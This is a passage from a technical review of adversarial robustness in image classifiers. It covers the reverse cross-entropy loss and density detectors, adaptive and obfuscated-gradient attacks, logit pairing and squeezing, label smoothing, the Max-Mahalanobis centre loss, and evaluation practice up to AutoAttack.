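∇ₓL = −(1 − pᵧ) · [ ∇ₓUᵧ − (1/(N − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ᵧ ∇ₓUᵢ ]

The gradient now points away from the correct class and towards the average of all the wrong ones. If the directions towards different wrong classes conflict, they partly cancel, and the average may not lead efficiently to any of them.

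A small example shows how much this can matter. A classifier has two inputs, a correct class, and two wrong classes, A and B. The correct class's logit leads each of the others by 5. Raising the first input by 1 reduces the lead over A by 10 and increases the lead over B by 10. Raising the second input by 1 reduces both leads by 1. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.5.

| Attack | Change to the inputs | Lead over A | Lead over B |
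|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| FGSM | 0, +0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One step towards A | +0.5, +0.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

The effects of the first input cancel in the average, so FGSM does not change it and fails. A step aimed at A succeeds with the same perturbation budget. If the leads had been 4 and 6 instead of 5 and 5, A would have been about seven times as likely as B, and FGSM would have found the successful direction without being aimed at A.

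A small change to the input can remove this form of gradient masking. If the attacker raises the first input by 0.1, the leads become 4 and 6, and the gradient points towards A. PGD starts from a random point, so it would usually break the tie. In a real network the probabilities are never exactly equal, and a many-step attack can enlarge a small difference with each step. The averaging should therefore affect FGSM more than PGD.

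The factor 1 − pᵧ shrinks the gradient as the network becomes more confident, which is the softmax saturation that made defensive distillation look strong. The formula gives no reason to expect more saturation from RCE than from ordinary training. Suppose training stops when the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit has fallen to 0.001. With ordinary cross-entropy, the correct class then has a probability of 0.999, and its logit leads the others by about 9.1. With RCE, the correct class has a probability of 0.001 before negation and 0.925 afterwards, as in the earlier example. Its lead is only 4.7, and 1 − pᵧ is 0.075 instead of 0.001. Actual networks may train well beyond this point.

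An attacker can avoid both effects by aiming at one wrong class at a time. If the attacker lowers the loss for a target class t, and the network is confident in the correct class, the gradient is close to

∇ₓUᵧ − ∇ₓUₜ

The gradient of a targeted attack has nearly full size, and the other wrong classes barely influence its direction. The Carlini–Wagner attack works on the logits, so neither high confidence nor equal probabilities for the wrong classes can shrink its gradient. With ten classes, the attacker can try all nine wrong classes as targets and keep the best result.

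### Results against an attacker who ignores the detector

In most of the 2018 tests, the attacker tried to fool the network without considering the detector. Pang and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen clean image gets a higher score from the detector than a randomly chosen adversarial one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing. For the kernel-density detector on ResNet-32, the results were:

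| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| FGSM in many small steps | 90.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 96.2% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 91.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

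RCE improved detection in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest gain was against high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, where the AUC rose from 75.4% to 91.8%. Detection of FGSM on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.0%. The averaged gradient is unlikely to explain the gains, since most of them were against attacks that target a particular class or use the logits.

However, the AUC doesn't measure how many attacks get through at a usable threshold. A detector could reach 91.8% by scoring five-sixths of the adversarial images lower than every clean image and the remaining sixth just like clean images. An attacker who can make several attempts would need only one to fall in that sixth.

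On CIFAR-10, RCE raised the AUC of the wrong-class entropy from 50.2% to 94.7% against the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, but the AUC reached only 53.6% against the high-confidence version. The cat and dog example would lead us to expect this, because a high-confidence attack moves the image well past the boundary, where the original class no longer stands out. Confidence alone had an AUC of 0.2% against that attack, since the adversarial images almost always received higher confidence than the clean ones.

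Many-step FGSM had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. The AUC for confidence was 0.7% on the RCE network, so the network nearly always classified the attack's images more confidently than clean ones. A many-step attack using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss could evidently still make the network misclassify images confidently, though the AUC doesn't measure how often.

With the detector off, Pang and colleagues also plotted the network's accuracy under FGSM, its many-step version, an attack that steps towards the least likely class, and JSMA. The perturbations went up to 0.2 on a pixel scale of length 1, or 51/255. Wiyatno and colleagues went too far in concluding from these results that RCE makes a network more robust in general. Two of the four attacks follow the cross-entropy gradient for the correct class, which equal wrong-class probabilities can distort, and none of the four searches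 for the smallest change that closes the gap between two logits.

A smaller experiment supports the narrower claim that RCE helps the detector. Pang and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network and the RCE network both still classified most of them correctly. But in the ordinary network, the noisy images had quite different densities from the clean ones, and the detector couldn't tell them from images made by JSMA or the high-confidence attack. In the RCE network, clean and noisy images had similar densities, so RCE should cause fewer false alarms on harmless noise.

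### The earlier defeat of the density detector

A detector that works against an unsuspecting attacker may fail once the attacker knows about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined, which came from seven papers and included kernel density estimation. They used ordinary networks, so their results concern the detectors and not RCE training.

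On CIFAR-10, their standard L2 attack was enough. They used it to make the nearest adversarial example for each test image, then compared the densities of the two images. The adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time, so by the detector's measure it was usually more normal than the original.

This is hard to reconcile with the 95.3% that Pang and colleagues reported for the same detector and attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If 80% of adversarial images have a higher density than their own originals, an adversarial image must have a higher density than a random clean image at least 32% of the time, so the AUC could be at most 68%. (The 32% minimum occurs when the other 20% are the images with the highest original densities and the attack reduces their densities to almost nothing.) The networks, the width σ and the attack settings may all have differed. The detector's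 performance on ordinary networks seems to depend heavily on such details, and the size of RCE's improvement might too.

On MNIST the detector did catch the standard attack, and Carlini and Wagner had to adapt it. They added a second penalty to the loss they were minimising:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( f(x′) + f₂(x′) ), with f₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − η, 0 )

The squared distance and f come from their original L2 attack. The new term f₂ is positive when the image's density is too low and zero otherwise. They set η so that the cutoff was the median density of the training images.

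The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector would usually catch, and then used that image as the starting point for minimising the full expression. Separating these two phases allowed a different constant c for each. To save time, the attack initially estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of the whole training set.

The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 on an unprotected network to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker without the defender's training data. They gave the defender 95% of the data and built their own density estimate from the remaining 5%, and the attack succeeded with the same distortion. They thought the detector was stronger on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image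 with the most similar training images. Related methods were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

### The white-box test of RCE

Pang and colleagues tested their own defence with this adapted attack. The attacker knew the network's weights and the detector, which made this a much better test than most defences of the time received. They reported the share of adversarial images for which f₂ was still positive at the end, and the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

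| Training | MNIST, f₂ still positive | MNIST, distortion | CIFAR-10, f₂ still positive | CIFAR-10, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 17.12 | 0% | 1.26 |
| RCE | 77% | 31.59 | 12% | 3.89 |

RCE made the attack harder on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 only 12% of the adversarial images failed to satisfy the penalty. The other 88% fooled the network and had a higher density than half of the training images. A detector with its threshold at the median density would also reject about half of all normal images. A usable threshold would therefore have to be lower, and some of the 12% might pass it.

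The distortion on CIFAR-10 roughly tripled but remained small. The adapted attack needed a root-mean-square change of 3.89 on the 0–255 scale, about half that of an FGSM step at ε = 8/255, which moves nearly every pixel value by 8. The comparison is rough because the norms differ and the adapted attack's images may exceed an L∞ limit of 8/255. With pixels between 0 and 1, the adapted attack's L2 distance is about 0.85, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary network and 1.74 for the full FGSM step.

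On MNIST, the distortion of 31.59 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 3.5. Carlini and Wagner had needed a distance of 3.81 to evade the same kind of detector on an ordinary network. This comparison makes the near doubling in the table less impressive, but it doesn't show that RCE had no effect, because the networks and attack settings were different.

The 77% on MNIST also deserves some suspicion. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it could in principle turn the image into a real training digit of the target class. About half of those digits have densities above the median, and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly. A solution with f₂ = 0 therefore exists for practically every starting image, though it may be far away. If the attack doesn't find one, the search has failed, so the 77% shows that RCE made the search harder, not that 77% of images had no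 adversarial example able to pass the detector.

Pang and colleagues' test of a combined defence has the same problem more severely. The adapted attack fooled the density detector but not a check on the network's confidence, because it stopped as soon as the target class was narrowly ahead. They therefore required the attack to make the target's logit lead by 5. f₂ then remained positive for every adversarial image on both datasets, and they concluded that the attack has difficulty fooling both measures at once.

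The figure was also 100% for the ordinary networks, so the result is not evidence for RCE. It also does not show that combining the two measures is secure. A real image of the target class will often have both a high density and a lead of more than 5, so suitable solutions should exist here too.

Carlini and Wagner had run into a similar failure with another detector, which randomly switches off units and checks whether the network's answer changes. Their first adapted attack left 60% of adversarial images detectable. If they had stopped there, the defence would have looked fairly strong. The attack fell short because the detector's score depended on softmax probabilities, which vary over many orders of magnitude, so no single constant c suited the whole search. They had to replace the loss function to defeat the detector.

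Taking the logarithm of the density could also leave the attacker without a usable gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−104) rounds to zero, so the computed density is zero if an image is more than about ten times σ away from every training image of the target class. An attacker can avoid this by computing the logarithm of the sum directly, without first computing the tiny terms. It is unclear whether rounding caused the failures in Pang and colleagues' tests, but a new test should rule it out. The new test could also start the search from a real image of the target class, which already passes the detector, and move back towards the original.

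The adapted attack also took longer against RCE networks. With nine rounds of search of up to 10,000 steps each, it averaged about 1,300 seconds per image, compared with about 700 against an ordinary network. That increase would not deter a serious attacker.

### Attacks through a substitute network

Pang and colleagues also considered an attacker who doesn't have the defender's weights. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-32 with the adapted attack and tested whether the density detector on a ResNet-56 could recognise them. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was:

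| Defender's ResNet-56 | Images from an ordinary ResNet-32 | Images from an RCE ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 90.8% |
| RCE | 89.1% | 84.9% |

For both defenders, the attack worked best when the attacker's network was trained the same way as the defender's. An informed attacker would therefore use an RCE network against an RCE defender, so the fair comparison is between 75.0% and 84.9%. RCE helped by about ten points, but testing it only with images from an ordinary network would have suggested a gain of 14. Ensemble adversarial training had shown the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the most effective examples came from another ensemble-trained network.

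The evidence for RCE still comes from its inventors' own experiments. No one appears to have independently tested it with an adaptive attack, although other researchers have retested related losses. Wiyatno and colleagues call the method reliable in their 2019 survey, but they rely on the original results and ran no new attacks.

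## 2018–2020: Smoothing defences under stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner had defeated distillation and the density detector with a separate attack for each. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for a weakness that many defences share. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose inventors all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were of little or no use to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the inventors had set.

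Athalye and colleagues called this fault obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. FGSM-trained networks also have masked gradients, but only as a result of training.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero.

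The attack on such defences is the backward pass differentiable approximation. Let g be the operation that spoils the gradient and f the rest of the network. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, f(g(x)), but replaces g with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If g only cleans the image slightly, so that g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

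∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), computed at z = g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.54 changes nothing, so the true derivative is zero. Replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass shows which way the output will move once the pixel passes 0.55 and the rounded value jumps. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then fooling a different network.

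Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random changes each time it processes an image. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over k draws of the random change t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

If the gradient for a pixel averages 1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time and the average of ten draws has the right sign 85% of the time. Averaging ten draws per step reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The defence had previously been tested with a single gradient step.

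Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long loop of computations. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains. PixelDefend, for example, used a model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. The attacker can skip the loop in the backward pass, or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, also belongs to this group. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

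These results are for ε = 0.031. Random resizing and padding used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy reported by its inventors | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
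| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The 30% in the second row is worse than adversarial training achieves by itself. The network was trained against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so its training didn't include the stronger examples.

Two of the nine defences withstood the attacks, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network below 47% at ε = 0.031. They also could not reduce the accuracy of Na and colleagues' cascade-trained network below the claimed level, but that was only about 16% at half the perturbation size.

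None of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients was a smoothing loss. A network trained with a smoothing loss is still an ordinary network, with no rounding or randomness for an attacker to work around. Later attacks on these networks mostly used familiar methods with more steps, more starting points or a better choice of loss.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Many-step attacks had defeated every earlier attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) applied PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 processors for about six days. Their network, trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, reached only 3.9% accuracy under the strongest of their white-box attacks, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network trained on one-step attacks.

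They then added a smoothing term. If x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ, adversarial logit pairing minimises

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖Z(xᵢ) − Z(x̃ᵢ)‖²

where J is the loss for adversarial training and m the number of images in the batch. Adversarial training already rewards the network for giving both images the same class. The new term also rewards it for giving them the same logits. With this term, accuracy rose to 27.9% at ε = 16/255.

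The attacks behind that figure took at most ten steps and always aimed at a specific wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, and confusing these hardly counts as a failure.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code cut accuracy sharply. Under a targeted attack of up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen wrong class. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

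Around some images the loss was lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD increased it more slowly but still found an adversarial example. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the use of targeted attacks. Forcing a network to predict a chosen class is harder than causing any mistake, so surviving a targeted attack is only weak evidence that a defence works.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore belong to different networks. But the 27.9% was measured with ten-step attacks, which had proved far too short for the released network.

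Kannan and colleagues also used a logit-paired network to make adversarial examples against an ensemble-trained Inception v3. These examples cut its accuracy to 47.1%, from 66.6% under the previous worst transferred attack. This result doesn't depend on whether logit pairing works as a defence. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the examples transferred well because their source network had trained on many-step attacks, unlike the source networks in the earlier tests.

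### More steps and more starting points

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two losses that take less compute because they need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. They had included it only as a comparison and were surprised that it worked. They suspected that it helped by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

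Small logits don't protect a model by themselves, because shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't change how far an input must move to change the predicted class. Logit squeezing helps only if training shrinks the gap between the top logit and the others proportionally less than it shrinks that gap's gradient with respect to the input.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three losses. No squeezed or clean-paired networks were publicly available, so they trained their own. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the logit-paired network in the table is one that Kannan and colleagues had released. Mosbach and colleagues attacked each network with standard PGD settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally from many random starting points, counting an image as robust only if it survived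 every start. On MNIST, the standard attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starts. On the other datasets, the strongest attack took 400 steps from each of 100 starts. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere.

| Dataset and training | Standard PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
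| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Under standard PGD, logit squeezing looks better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and so does logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training does better in both cases.

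The losses had created many local maxima around each image, where an attack gets stuck. More starting points help because only one needs to succeed. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, the chance that 10,000 runs all fail is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.005%. Mosbach and colleagues found MNIST images on which only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a high loss.

SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the input, did not expose the problem when run from a single starting point, and the squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy. SPSA doesn't use the network's own gradient, but it still has to maximise the same bumpy loss.

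Adversarial logit pairing did better when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with PGD training. When half the training images were clean, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST, from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet. When all of them were adversarial, it changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points respectively. Each test used 1,000 images, so 0.2 points is two images. Pairing therefore seems to recover some of the robustness a network loses by training on clean images, but adds little else. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't rule out that even these gains came from a distorted loss.

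They also confirmed Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that training on untargeted attacks gives better robustness than training on targeted ones. That may partly explain why PGD training had done so poorly on ImageNet.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing as a replacement

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, made the strongest case for the low-compute losses. To study what adversarial training does to a network, they estimated the smallest successful L∞ change by dividing the correct class's lead by the slope of that lead. Weng and colleagues' guarantee uses the same ratio, but Shafahi and colleagues measured the slope only at the image. They found that adversarial training reduced both the lead and the slope, but reduced the slope by a larger factor. If the lead falls from 6 to 2 and the slope from 200 to 40, for example, the estimate rises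 from 0.03 to 0.05.

Logit squeezing and label smoothing aim to reproduce the effect of adversarial training without adversarial examples. Logit squeezing adds β times the overall size of the logits to the loss. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class, here far more than usual. With α = 0.95 and ten classes, the target is 0.145 for the correct class and 0.095 for each wrong class, so a network that fits these labels exactly gives the correct class a logit only 0.42 higher than the others.

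On MNIST, networks trained with the smoothing or squeezing loss but no noise had 0% accuracy under PGD. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images greatly improved accuracy, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to the noise spreading the smoother behaviour to points around the images.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best logit-squeezed network kept 49.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, compared with 46.9% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The squeezed network was also more accurate on clean images, at 90.5% compared with 87.3%, and needed much less computation to train.

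Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the squeezed network with more steps:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 42.4% |
| 400 | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.9% |

They described this fall as slight, but it was nearly nine points, three times the network's original advantage. They acknowledged that the squeezed network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. Nine random restarts of an attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, but they did not report combining many restarts with many steps, which had mattered most in Mosbach and colleagues' tests.

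The attack's loss mattered even more for some label-smoothed networks. One kept 53.9% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss but 40.7% when it used the logit-based loss. Another kept 46.8% and 19.3%, respectively. Strong label smoothing makes the wrong classes almost equally likely, so part of the difference could come from the cross-entropy gradient averaging over those classes, as in an RCE network.

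To check for gradient masking, Shafahi and colleagues let the attacker change the image without limit, and accuracy fell to zero. This shows that PGD was not completely broken, but it provides little evidence about how well PGD works with small perturbations, because an attack that can turn any picture into any other doesn't need a good gradient.

Mosbach and colleagues' results don't directly refute these figures, because their CIFAR-10 networks were smaller and had weaker squeezing, and their attacks used twice the budget. At 40.9%, Shafahi and colleagues' network still looks far more robust than an undefended one. But that figure is an upper bound from a single type of attack, and PGD had already tended to get stuck on this kind of network.

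### Guided complement entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, proposed a loss with nearly the same aim as RCE. It rewards a network for being confident in the correct class and for spreading the remaining probability evenly. Let H be the wrong-class entropy that RCE's first detector measured, here leaving out the correct class rather than the predicted one. For one image and N classes, the loss is

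L_GCE = −F_y(x)^α · H / log(N − 1)

(The published formula has the opposite sign, which would reward uneven probabilities among the wrong classes.) The loss approaches its minimum of −1 as the probability of the correct class approaches 1 and the wrong classes share the remainder equally. With α = 1/3, the value used in the robustness tests, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −0.79 if the wrong classes share the other 0.5 equally, and 0 if one of them has all of it. The factor F_y^α keeps the incentive to equalise the wrong classes small until the network starts to get the image right.

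Chen and colleagues presented this as robustness at no extra cost, since training needs no adversarial examples and ordinary error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.0% to 7.2%. The robustness depended heavily on the attack. At ε = 0.04, about 10/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.8% | 41.2% |
| 10 steps from the original image | 0.3% | 19.6% |
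| 40 steps with momentum | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 40-step PGD from a random start | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, no fixed budget | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The original tests therefore already included the stronger attack, and most of the 41.2% is lost under it. This is consistent with the averaged gradient described for RCE, but a jagged loss could also produce it.

Results from the momentum attack, which adds up past gradients to keep a steady direction, also suggest masking. Raising its budget fivefold, to 0.2, reduced accuracy only from 15.4% to 12.7%, while PGD at the same budget reduced it to 1.7%. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 25.6% of digits, although it has no fixed budget and so should succeed on every image if its search works.

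Chen and colleagues also used their loss in PGD training. Accuracy rose from 41.50% to 41.57% at ε = 0.04 and from 12.93% to 13.16% at ε = 0.08, differences too small to count as a gain.

These figures do not establish how robust an RCE network is. RCE uses a different loss to equalise the probabilities, and its inventors' main claim was about a detector, which Chen and colleagues did not use.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

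Pang's group, which had developed RCE, meanwhile moved away from softmax training altogether. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it does not push a network to keep images of the same class close together in its final hidden layer. They wanted dense clusters there because earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and they hoped that a dense cluster would act like a larger supply of examples.

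Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss fixes a point μ_y for each class before training and pulls the hidden values h(x) towards it:

L_MMC(x, y) = ½ · ‖h(x) − μ_y‖²

All the centres have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and lie as far apart in angle as possible. The network assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest to h(x). When h(x) is exactly at the correct centre, it is equally far from all the others, so this loss also evens out the scores of the wrong classes. Dense clusters don't guarantee robustness, though, because a small change to the pixels can still move h(x) a long way.

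Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to the MMC loss. The untargeted version moved h(x) away from the correct centre, and the targeted version moved it towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an MMC network had 36.0% accuracy under 10-step untargeted PGD and 24.8% under 50 steps, while an ordinary network had 3.6% under 50-step untargeted PGD. The MMC network's accuracy under the targeted attack was 26.6% after 50 steps, and they reported that 100 or 200 steps made no difference.

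In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially weakened thirteen recent defences, including MMC. They said that the MMC paper had no adaptive evaluation. This is unfair, given the attacks just described, but those attacks did turn out to be inadequate.

They first noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This is because the logits are the negative squared distances to the class centres. For ten evenly spread centres of length 10, the squared distance between any two is 2 · 10² · (1 + 1/9), or about 222. An image at its own class's centre therefore has a probability of about e⁻²²² for each wrong class, low enough to cause the same saturation as in defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, the remedy used against defensive distillation, reduced MMC's accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

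Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised ‖h(x) − μᵢ‖² for each wrong class i in turn, keeping any attempt that succeeded. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

That is essentially Pang and colleagues' targeted loss, so most of the difference probably comes from trying all nine wrong classes, whereas they appear to have targeted only one per image. If each attempt left 26.6% of images correctly classified and the nine attempts were independent, only about seven images in a million would still be classified correctly after all nine. The attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how much testing a single target can overstate robustness.

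The untargeted version had a different fault. An attack could maximise this loss and still leave the answer unchanged, because moving h(x) away from the correct centre doesn't necessarily bring it closer to another. For example, moving h(x) from μ_y to 2μ_y raises the loss from 0 to 50, but μ_y is still the nearest centre. Moving it halfway to a wrong centre reaches the decision boundary with a loss of only about 28.

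This also explains why a gradient-free check gave false reassurance. As Pang and colleagues increased the number of random samples per SPSA step, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% under 10-step PGD. They concluded that the network wasn't masking its gradient. But both attacks optimised the same kind of objective, so comparing their results couldn't show that the objective was poor.

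The re-test covered MMC alone, not MMC combined with PGD training. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the combination reached 53.5% accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.8% for PGD training with cross-entropy. At 16/255, the cross-entropy network fell to 16.0% and the combined network to 45.1%. The small drop could mean that the combined network is unusually robust, or that PGD was again using the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, so the same nine-target attack is needed to rule out the second explanation.

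## 2019–2026: How robustness is tested and masking is detected

The flawed tests of logit pairing, label smoothing and the MMC loss used attacks that took too few steps, started from too few points, aimed at only one wrong class or maximised a loss that didn't lead to mistakes. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues set out principles for avoiding such errors. Other researchers have since built automatic attacks and ways of checking whether an attack is working.

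### The test as a procedure

A careful white-box test has five stages:

1. State the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and may change.
2. Run PGD until more steps no longer lower the accuracy, then repeat it from many random starting points.
3. Repeat the attack with other losses, such as the gap between two logits, and aim at each wrong class in turn.
4. Try adversarial examples made on other networks, and attacks that use no gradients.
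5. Work out why the defence might have stopped these attacks, and design a new one that avoids the obstacle.

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack.

The threat model comes first because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that has no stated limits. The tester must also stay within those limits, so an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2 doesn't refute a claim of robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. The defender may keep a small secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh random numbers for each image qualify, but a fixed vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

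Random testing can't replace the search for a worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The second and third stages deal with the faults that inflated the results for smoothing losses. The fourth stage looks for examples that the network's own gradient doesn't reveal. Transferred examples should come from another network with the same kind of training as the defended one.

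The fifth stage has no fixed procedure. Researchers tuned the standard attacks against older defences, so their default settings may work badly against a new one. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to change their frame of mind completely once the defence is finished, and to try as hard as they can to break it.

### AutoAttack

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated much of the middle of this procedure. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

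- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a margin-ratio loss, the "difference of logits ratio".
- FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps the changes that bring a mistake closer.

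Talluri (2026) writes in *Auto-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten points.

The margin-ratio loss removes the problem that made defensive distillation look strong. Let Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and Z₍₃₎ be the three largest logits in descending order. For an image whose correct class is y, the loss is

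DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

The numerator contains the correct class's lead over its closest rival, so the loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same number multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, and the ratio stays the same. So does its input gradient. Suppose the correct class comes first in each of these lists of logits:

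| Logits | Cross-entropy loss | Margin-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.025 | −4/5 = −0.8 |
| 600, 200, 100 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, stored as zero | −400/500 = −0.8 |
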